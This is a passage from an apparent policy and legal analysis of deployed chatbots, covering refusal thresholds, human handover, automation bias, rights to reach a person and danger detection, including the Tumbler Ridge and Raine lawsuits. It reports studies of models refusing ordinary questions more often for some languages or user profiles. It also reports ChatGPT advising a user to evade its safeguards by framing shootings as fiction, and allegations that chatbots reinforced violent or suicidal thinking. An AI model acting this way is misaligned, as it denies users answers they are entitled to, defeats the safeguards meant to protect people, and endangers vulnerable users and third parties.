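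Declining some groups' questions more often than others' raises questions of equality law. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a business that serves the public can discriminate indirectly by using a practice that looks neutral but puts people of one race, religion or other protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it can justify the practice. Language is not itself a protected characteristic, but it is often linked to nationality or ethnic origin.

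Whether a general-purpose model declines can depend on the user's profile or language. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), a Claude model answered "nuclear" to a school science question when it had no user profile, but refused the question as being about bombs when the profile described a Russian with little education. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that, with two longer versions of the prompt, Grok declined to answer Swiss ballot questions 50% to 73% of the time in French but 22% to 27% of the time in German.

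Speakers of larger languages can be at a disadvantage too. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the neutral English prompts about a "Black person". *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that refusal rates depended on the group a prompt was about. Neither finding shows that a model treats Black users worse, which a discrimination claim would usually depend on. But people often ask about their own group, so a deployer that finds this pattern should check which users are being refused.

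A system can decline some users' questions more often than others' even when it applies the same confidence threshold to everyone. If it is well calibrated but less accurate in Polish than in English, it will decline Polish questions more often. Lowering the threshold for Polish would equalise coverage, but Polish speakers would get more wrong answers. Better Polish source documents would improve both coverage and accuracy, and a deployer that had tried this would find it easier to justify any remaining difference.

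A refusal feature can also be used as evidence against the company that built it. Kahana's argument about Nippon Life's suit depends on showing that OpenAI could have built a limit, and a working refusal feature is good evidence that one was feasible. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a safeguard added after the harm to prove negligence or a defect, but can use it to prove feasibility if the defendant disputes that. This restriction does not cover safeguards that existed before the harm. If an airline used a threshold in English but switched it off in French, a French-speaking customer could cite the English threshold as evidence that the airline could have kept it on in French.

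### Setting and auditing the threshold

The deployer should set a separate threshold for each class of question, because L and c differ widely between questions about baggage limits and questions about refunds. For each class, it collects real questions, has the system draft answers, and has staff mark them right or wrong. It then uses one part of this sample to correct the score and applies the formula to get the threshold.

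The deployer then tests the result on a separate part of the sample. According to *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), a score can rank errors well without guaranteeing the error rate of the answers it lets through. To be 95% confident that this error rate, called selective risk, is below 2%, the deployer needs 149 answers above the threshold with no errors, or about 520 with five errors.

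An acceptable average error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes how a single threshold can meet its overall target while most of the errors occur on hard questions. If half the answers concern simple tickets and 2% of those are wrong, an overall error rate of 10% means that 18% of the other answers are wrong. The deployer should run the test separately for each language and for the ticket types that cause most complaints.

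All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the test questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) states that its own method, which tunes a threshold on past data, carries no guarantee once the questions shift. A strike or a new fare rule can change what people ask overnight. A model update can also make the score less reliable, since *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated. Each of these events is a reason to repeat the test.

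Routine audits should include the questions the system declined. Complaints mostly reveal wrong answers, because people who get a refusal tend to leave without complaining, so a deployer guided by complaints will keep raising the threshold for answering. *RefusalBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that answer from documents, counts false refusals and missed refusals separately. A deployer can do the same by keeping a sample of the withheld drafts and having staff mark them as if the system had sent them. For policy refusals, staff can check whether the rule was meant to cover the question.

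The answers just above and below the threshold are the most informative about whether it is set correctly. With a threshold of 0.92, about 92% of these answers should be right. If 99% are right, the system is withholding answers users would be better off having, and if 80% are right, it is giving answers it should withhold. Overall selective risk can look acceptable in either case because most answers are far from the threshold.

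The deployer should also record the values of B, L and c it used and who chose them, because a court that judges the deployer by its design decisions will want to see that record. If the airline set L at $60, the record shows that it considered what its customers stood to lose. If it set L at $1.20 because only 2% of losses lead to claims, it would find it very hard to explain to a customer why it left out the other $58.80 of the loss.

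## Handing questions to human staff

If the hypothetical airline's assistant declines a fifth of its 100,000 monthly questions, it leaves 20,000 unanswered. The airline can pass these to its staff, but this helps passengers only if someone with the authority to resolve the question gets to it in time.

### How a handover works

Deployers commonly use four triggers, and each misses some cases.

| Trigger | How the system detects it | What it misses |
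|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a person | A button, or a classifier that recognises the request | Users who don't know that the answer is wrong |
| Low confidence | A score below the threshold | Wrong answers with high scores |
| High stakes | The class of question or the sum involved | Costly questions that the classifier puts in a cheap class |
| Repeated failure | The user rephrases a question or rejects several answers | Users who give up after one bad answer |

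The triggers work better together. For example, if the airline sends every question about a refund over $500 to staff, a confidently wrong answer about a large refund never reaches the passenger. Users should also be able to ask for a person at any point and reach one without having to explain the problem to the assistant again.

Staff should receive the whole transcript, the booking, the passages the system retrieved and the reason for the handover. The representative who took Moffatt's phone call apparently had no transcript. A summary written by the model saves reading time, but it can repeat the model's misunderstanding, so staff should be able to open the transcript with one click. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) lists missing context and broken escalation paths among the problems that call-centre managers have quietly worked around for years.

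Staff also need authority. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, a consumer advocate's article, argues that customers should reach someone who can make a decision. A clerk who can only read out the policy page is little more useful than a fixed text. The airline could let front-line staff refund up to $700 without approval, which would cover a loss like Moffatt's, and name a manager to decide larger claims.

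How quickly staff must respond depends on when the loss will occur. A passenger about to pay for a funeral flight needs an answer within minutes, while one asking about luggage for next month can wait a day. Staff should therefore answer questions in order of how soon the loss will occur, rather than in order of arrival.

While the user waits for staff, the assistant should say how long the wait will be and whether a deadline may pass before then. It should also tell the user not to act on any earlier answer that staff are checking. It should promise a callback only if the staff schedule has room for one, because the user may rely on the promise. The airline can also date a refund claim from when the passenger first asked, so that waiting in its queue doesn't make the claim late.

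### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the staff are. Suppose the assistant has an 85% chance of being right about a visa rule, and the airline's staff, who rarely deal with visas, are right 70% of the time. With a threshold of 92%, the assistant would hand the question to people who are more likely to get it wrong.

In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to pass a case to a person only where that person is likelier to be right. Researchers had already posed the problem when Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supplied the training method that much later work builds on. Their system chooses among a fixed set of answers, and they add one more option, "defer". Each training example includes the right answer y and the person's answer m. The system assigns a probability to every option, and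 training minimises

−log P(y) − 1[m = y] log P(defer),

where 1[m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the system for learning the right answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on examples the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the system ends up deferring exactly when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as its own. The person may do better because of information the system lacks, such as a note on the passenger's booking.

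Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs in ten categories, using a simulated person whose mistakes they drew from real people's labels. The simulated person alone was right 95.22% of the time, and the system and person together 96.29%. The system labelled about 52% of the photographs itself and got 99.2% of those right, so the person was right on only about 93% of the rest, which were harder than average. A simpler method, which estimated the system's and the person's confidence separately and compared them, scored 95.09%, nearly as high as the person alone, and handed over only about a fifth of the photographs. A deployer short of staff might well prefer it.

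Handing cases to a fair reviewer can still produce an unfair result. In another of their experiments, a classifier looked for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. It wrongly flagged harmless tweets at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. For a simulated moderator, who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 3 points. When the simpler method combined the classifier with the moderator, the gap grew to 44.9 points. A deployer that tests its assistant and its staff separately could miss this effect.

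The comparison also has to include the cost of the handover. Let p be the system's chance of being right, q the staff's, and h the cost of staff time and the user's wait. With B and L as before, a handover is better than an answer when

(q − p)(B + L) > h.

Suppose six minutes of staff time costs $2, waiting costs the passenger $1, and staff are right 98% of the time. With B at $3 and L at $60, the airline should hand over when p is below about 0.93. This threshold is slightly higher than the 0.92 that applies when the airline can only answer or refuse, because a handover is worth a little more than a refusal here.

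Early methods for deciding when to hand a case to a person assumed that the person was always available and equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's accuracy vary with how many cases they have already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most methods that include workload limits still learn their rule for assigning cases from past data.

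Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that learns while it operates and can send questions to a queue for human review. Each handover delays everyone who joins the queue later, so the penalty for a handover grows with the queue. The best policy hands over a question when the system's chance of being right is below 1 − M/c, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer and M is the full penalty for one more handover, including those delays. In the main experiments, the penalties were 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and reviewers had a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. With these values and an empty queue, the best policy hands over a question only if the system has less than about a 69% chance of getting it right. This limit falls as the queue grows.

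This policy minimises total cost, but it can disadvantage individual users. On a busy day, a passenger would receive a doubtful answer that staff would have checked on a quiet day. The model allows only answering and handing over, but an airline can also decline to answer. It should do so when the queue is full and a mistake would be expensive.

Such a system also has trouble learning from its mistakes, because it gets feedback on an answer only if a person reviews it. If it becomes too confident about one kind of question, it stops handing those questions over, and the error goes undetected. Saketos and colleagues have the system assume the worst about its accuracy until reviews show otherwise. The danger was clearest on medical exam questions, where they used the agreement among 20 answers from small models as the confidence score. Even when all 20 agreed, the larger of the two models in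 the main tests was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best learning method. An airline can guard against the same problem by having staff check a random sample of confident answers.

### How many staff it takes

At six minutes each, 20,000 declined questions take 2,000 hours a month. If each employee has 130 hours a month for this work after leave, training and breaks, the airline needs 16 people. With eight, it has 1,040 hours, enough for 10,400 questions. The other 9,600 are handed over but go unanswered.

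At $20 an hour, leaving those 9,600 questions unanswered saves the airline $19,200 in wages. If each passenger loses $2, as with a refusal, the passengers are together about $26,300 worse off than if staff had answered, but this loss doesn't appear in the airline's accounts.

Even 16 people would not be enough for a service that runs day and night. Questions arrive unevenly, and staff who are idle at four in the morning cannot use that time to answer the evening's questions. If questions arrive at random but at the same average rate all month, standard queueing formulas give the following waits.

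| Staff on duty at all times | Staff employed | Average wait | Passengers waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 23 minutes | 50% |
| 4 | 23 | 2 minutes | 2% |

Three people on duty can handle the monthly total, but they are busy 93% of the time, so a short burst of questions takes hours to clear. A strike or a storm would create much longer queues than either row shows.

The 20,000 questions also exclude those from passengers who get an answer but still want a person. In a company survey cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. If only 5% of the 80,000 passengers who receive an answer ask for a person, they would add 4,000 questions, which would require about three more full-time staff.

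An airline that cannot hire enough staff can improve its source documents so that the assistant declines fewer questions. Each percentage point of coverage gained this way saves 100 staff hours a month. Lowering the confidence threshold saves the same hours but makes the assistant answer wrongly where it would have declined. Staff should answer the costliest of the remaining questions first, and the airline should tell the other passengers at once that nobody will reply, so they can look elsewhere.

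### Whether people catch the errors

The vast majority of the research that Ben Green draws on in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) suggests that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Many oversight policies still rest on the hope that reviewers will be right, and Saketos and colleagues assume that they always are. Green argues that requiring unreliable oversight can do harm, because it gives agencies a false sense of security and makes the vendors and policymakers behind the system less accountable.

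Much of the problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Green was writing before chatbots became common, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

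AI advice can sway specialists too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of all assessments. The switches therefore left nine more assessments on the wrong side of the cut-off. This net effect depends on how often the advice was wrong, so it does not show that such tools make pathologists less accurate in practice.

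Another experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw AI advice and could then change their minds. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. These figures cover only people who follow bad advice, not reviewers who overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. The second failure is probably more common in a call centre where staff see only the cases that the assistant sends them.

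Even small rates like these can cancel out much of the benefit of review. Suppose staff check 1,000 draft answers, of which 50 are wrong. They fix 60% of the wrong answers but introduce errors into 2% of the right ones. They remove 30 errors and add 19, so 39 wrong answers go out instead of 50, a small improvement for the work of reading 1,000 drafts.

The experiments only partly support one reply to Green, which is that oversight fails because organisations do it badly and works when reviewers have time, independent information and the power to overrule the system. The pathologists' rate of automation bias was about 7% with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure, so extra time might make mistakes less serious without making them rarer. The labelling experiment is more encouraging, since it suggests that reviewers correct more errors when a correction takes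 less effort. Independent information should also help, because a clerk who sees only the draft and the passage the assistant retrieved cannot tell whether that passage still matches the live fare rules.

A clerk's power to overrule the assistant depends partly on how the airline manages its staff. If clerks can approve a draft with one click but must explain every change in writing, most will learn to approve. It is better for the clerk to answer from the documents first and then see the assistant's draft. This cannot be the only protection, because some of the pathologists gave up a view they had already formed.

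A deployer can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in some drafts, then removing any the reviewers miss before the drafts reach customers. About 90 planted errors are enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within ten percentage points. The deployer should also count how often reviewers make correct drafts wrong.

### Who takes the blame

Passing a question to staff can make the deployer's legal position worse if the answer is still wrong. Under the English taskforce's approach, a well-tested assistant's error may not count as negligence, but an airline is vicariously liable if a clerk carelessly gives a wrong answer. The handover therefore protects the airline only if staff make fewer or less expensive mistakes than the assistant would have.

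Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, has argued that the nearest human can end up taking the blame when an automated system fails. Inside the company, that may be the clerk who approves the drafts. Suppose the airline gives a clerk 20 seconds to approve each one. The clerk sees 180 drafts an hour, and if 5% are wrong, that makes nine. When one of these costs a passenger $600, the log shows that the clerk approved it, but probably not who chose the 20-second limit.

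An employee in this position may lose a bonus or a job, while the customer's claim still goes to the employer. A licensed professional, such as a physician who checks an AI system's prescriptions, may also face a malpractice suit and a complaint to the licensing board, so adding a reviewer could shift part of the loss from the deployer to that person. This is Green's worry about accountability in a commercial setting. The possibility of shifting the loss gives a deployer a bad reason to add a reviewer who cannot realistically catch many errors.

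The deployer can assign responsibility more fairly by recording how long the reviewer had, what the screen showed and who set the quota. Those records can also hurt the deployer in court, because a judge who sees that reviewers had 20 seconds for each draft may conclude that the review was never meant to find errors.

### Rights to reach a person

If an assistant cannot solve a customer's problem and does not hand over to a person, the customer ends up repeating the same conversation. In *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls this "chatbot purgatory" and considers it especially harmful for people with disputed debts or urgent questions about health care or legal rights.

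California's governor signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) on 28 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will apply to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), these businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment. The appointment must be within one business day, and the maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one (Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica).

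With three staff always on duty, the hypothetical airline would miss the 15-minute mark for half its customers, but it could offer them appointments for the next day. The practical limit is therefore closer to one business day, which is too late for someone who has to buy a ticket tonight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the June 2026 version of the bill, the duty to offer a way to request a person applied only during regular business hours, and customers could not sue under the bill themselves. A business also met the good-faith standard if it used "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" intended to achieve compliance.

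There is a case for this flexibility. When an earlier version required a person within five minutes, the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that the response times were too rigid. As the airline's queue shows, a company that staffs for the average hour will miss a fixed limit whenever demand jumps, and one that staffs for the worst hour will pay staff to sit idle. But a standard that excuses any commercially reasonable effort could also excuse a company that plans for eight staff when it needs 16.

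PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Its customers therefore don't pay for both the software and the clerk in those cases. But Zendesk earns nothing from those conversations, which gives it a reason to keep handovers rare.

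A narrower California law, AB 578, has applied to food delivery platforms since 1 January 2026. LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025) lists it as enacted in October 2025. According to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*, platforms must give customers access to a human representative when automation cannot resolve a problem. Congress has not passed a general federal right. A 2025 Senate bill would let customers ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States, but it lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

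Spanish law goes further, requiring large companies to answer customer service calls within three minutes and forbidding them to rely on automated systems alone. EU law gives consumers no general right to demand a person during a chatbot conversation, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, though it already prohibits businesses from making a chatbot the only way to contact them. The European Commission could add such a right in its planned Digital Fairness Act.

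A right to reach a person is less useful if that person cannot fix the problem. The June version of AB 1609 defined a customer service agent as a human who provides service or support on the company's behalf, but did not require the agent to have authority to grant a refund. A company could meet that definition with a clerk who reads from the same policy page as the chatbot.

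## Acting on signs that someone may be hurt

Someone who is thinking of suicide, or planning to attack others, may never ask to talk to a person, so the system has to detect the danger in what they write. The person best placed to act may be someone outside the conversation, such as a parent or a police officer, in which case the deployer has to decide whether to pass on something the user thought was private.

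### From a flag to an action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan conversations for signs of danger. Trained staff review each flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case to a more detailed investigation, which rates the risk against set criteria. The possible actions differ greatly in how much they would harm someone who was neither in danger nor dangerous.

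| Action | When OpenAI takes it | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Message with a crisis line | ChatGPT recognises distress in the conversation | A moment's irritation |
| Account ban | Staff find a serious breach of the rules | The account, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Notice to a parent | The system and reviewers see possible acute distress on a linked teenager's account | The teenager's trust, perhaps a family row |
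| Notice to a trusted contact | The system and reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm by an adult who has named a contact | Embarrassment, and a worried friend |
| Report to police | Staff see an imminent and credible risk to other people | Police at an innocent person's door |

Parents learn only what they need in order to help, and they cannot read the teenager's chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement, says that the newer trusted contact feature launched on 7 May 2026, is optional and allows one contact per user.

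OpenAI has treated self-harm differently from threats to others. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to professional help, and OpenAI does not report them to the police. This is sensible because officers who arrive unannounced can frighten or endanger a person in crisis.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced measures that come before any of these actions. If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will share less information that could help an attacker, and OpenAI plans to let it end chats in which the user fixates on violence (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). Ending a chat keeps the model from making things worse, but the model can then no longer persuade the user to get help.

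### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users in a month and 100 of them are in real danger of hurting themselves or someone else. A detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everybody else. That produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are in real danger.

This is the *base-rate problem*. When a test looks for something rare, even a small error rate among the many ordinary cases produces more false flags than there are real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares its detector to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate as in this example.

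The deployer can raise the threshold for a flag or have people check the flags. Suppose that with a higher threshold, the system flags 60% of people in danger and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Suppose also that if the deployer instead keeps the low threshold and adds reviewers, they confirm 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

| | People in danger found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
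|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High threshold | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Low threshold, then human review | 72 | 500 | 12.6% |

Even after review, about seven flags in eight are wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action the deployer takes. If acting on a real danger does good G on average, and acting on a false alarm does harm F, the deployer should act when the probability of danger is above F/(F + G). Suppose a crisis-line message does 1,000 times as much good for a person in danger as it does harm to anybody else. The threshold is then 0.1%, and the deployer should send the message on every flag. If a report to the police does only ten times as much good as harm, the threshold is 9.1%. Reviewed flags, of which about 12.5% are right, are just above that threshold, and unreviewed flags fall far below it, so a deployer needs a separate threshold for each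 action.

A second flag on the same user would raise the chance of real danger from 0.9% to about 45% if it were independent of the first. But flags on one person are rarely independent. For example, a novelist working on a thriller may set off the detector every day for a year.

At ten minutes each, reviewing the 10,089 flags from the low threshold takes about 1,680 hours a month, or 13 full-time employees. At the same rates, ChatGPT, with more than a billion weekly users, would need about 13,000 employees. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. A company in that position will be tempted to raise its threshold until its staff can review every flag, without anyone having decided that the extra missed cases are acceptable.

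Most of the people who lose privacy are in no danger. In the example, staff read the private conversations of 9,999 such people to find 90 who are in danger. Human review of chats also carries legal risk. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

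Suicidal thoughts are much more common than the example assumes. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially. If the rates still hold, they come to about 1.5 million and 700,000 people a week for a billion users. At a base rate of 0.15%, the example's detector would be right in about 12% of cases before anyone had reviewed them. (It would be finding people who talk about suicide, many of whom will not attempt it.)

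Planned attacks on other people are surely far rarer, which makes reports to the police the hardest case. OpenAI said it made over 200 such reports in the third quarter of 2026, about one for every five million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. The number could reflect a very strict threshold for reporting or very few dangerous users. We would need to know how many flags staff reviewed and what the police found to tell which. OpenAI plans to publish safety reports from early 2027.

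### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

OpenAI confirmed the main facts about Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected her account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it for breaches of the rules and to decide whether to report it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for reporting at the time. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its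 system for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would report the same account today. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

How OpenAI reached its decision is less certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some recommended telling the police, and that leaders overruled them. The people suing OpenAI allege that its investigators found a credible threat to real people, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overrode them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that in one complaint, the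 plaintiff alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and Altman ratified it. The plaintiff alleges this "on information and belief", which means believing it without claiming to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denies that public relations played any part.

The investigators and OpenAI's leaders could both have applied their own tests correctly, because a threat can be credible without being imminent, and this one came eight months before the attack. Requiring a threat to be both credible and imminent makes sense for a police officer deciding whether to break down a door, but much less for a company deciding whether to report something the police could look into at their own pace.

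Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April for negligence and supplying a defective product (NPR, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia later sued too (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). By 18 September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

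No court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chats secret, though she allowed narrow redactions, including of guidance on making weapons (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. That finding also bears on when companies can warn the authorities about users, although the Act already lets them report life-threatening emergencies.

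The chats will matter for the claim that ChatGPT was defective. The families say that GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used, reinforced her violent thoughts. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch). The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT also advised her to get round its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional. These accounts could all be true, because ChatGPT could have refused many of her requests and still reinforced her violent thoughts in other replies.

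For the failure-to-report claim, the plaintiffs also have to prove causation. They need evidence of what the Canadian police would have done with a report in June 2025, and of whether that would have kept weapons away from her until February 2026.

### Whether knowledge creates a duty to warn

The common law generally does not require people to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

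In a motion filed on 7 December, OpenAI argued that it has no such "special duty to warn". It has a fair point about the relationship, since a therapist examines a few dozen patients and is trained to judge them, while most ChatGPT users have never had contact with OpenAI's staff. A therapist's duty also usually concerns a victim the therapist can identify, and it is unclear whether Van Rootselaar named one in 2025.

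The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' best answer is that trained staff did read the shooter's conversations. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is much harder to use for Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's account and considered reporting it.

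This creates a bad incentive not to review conversations. If knowing about a danger brings a duty to warn, a company that reviews more conversations takes on more liability, while one that reviews none can truthfully say it didn't know. American law on child sexual abuse material already works somewhat like this, because online services must report such material when they know of it but have no general duty to search for it.

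The argument for a duty to report is still strong. The chatbot company may be the only one that has seen the plan, and it can send a report in minutes. If reporting is voluntary, the company can also weigh the embarrassment of a report against the safety of people who are not its customers. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the people who check these safety systems also profit from them, and he wants the law to require reporting.

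False reports are a serious objection to requiring companies to report threats. In the example, reviewers confirmed 500 false alarms for every million users, which would mean 500,000 at ChatGPT's size. A law that punished companies for failing to report but not for mistaken reports would push them to send most of these to the police, who would have less time for real threats. Companies would report too much, just as they would let chatbots refuse too many questions if refusals carried no penalty.

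If the duty to act covered signs that a company should have found, companies could not avoid liability by not looking. But every operator would then have to monitor private conversations, including small operators with little ability to protect the data they collect.

Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot or switch to another. OpenAI says that after a run of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the updates and would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is the defendant's account of one user, but if it is right, the safeguards led her to switch to a system whose operator had never flagged her. Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the reasoning in Walters, worries that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them, and adds that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear.

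A narrower duty would answer most of these objections. The law could require a company to report a threat to others once its own trained reviewers have concluded that the threat is credible, and protect the company from lawsuits over reports it makes in good faith. Few cases get that far, so the police would receive far fewer false reports. But the law would also have to require large operators to carry out some review, since otherwise they could avoid the duty by laying off their reviewers.

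### Lawsuits over self-harm

In self-harm cases, the injured person is the user, so the claims concern what the chatbot said and whether the company interrupted the conversation. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google that October.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A claimant who alleges a design defect can point to a missing safeguard without proving that any statement was false. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had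 agreed in principle to settle, and in April NPR described the case as still in settlement talks. A settlement would leave both of Conway's rulings as preliminary decisions by a single trial judge.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in California that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

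If the complaint is accurate, the base-rate problem does not explain this failure. That problem makes a single flag on an unknown user weak evidence, but hundreds of flags on one teenager, many of them strong, would justify much more than another message. The flags apparently led to no stronger action. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted a different weakness, that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content it should have blocked.

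State governments have since brought suits that do not depend on one family's loss. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first state to do so. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws, and Iowa is suing too (The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). They allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI misled the public into thinking the chatbot undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The Associated Press notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers.

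A state's deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people about its safeguards and whether it was true, so the state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A company that advertises alerts to parents therefore risks such a claim if the alerts don't arrive, a risk that a company with no alerts avoids.

### Laws that require a crisis protocol

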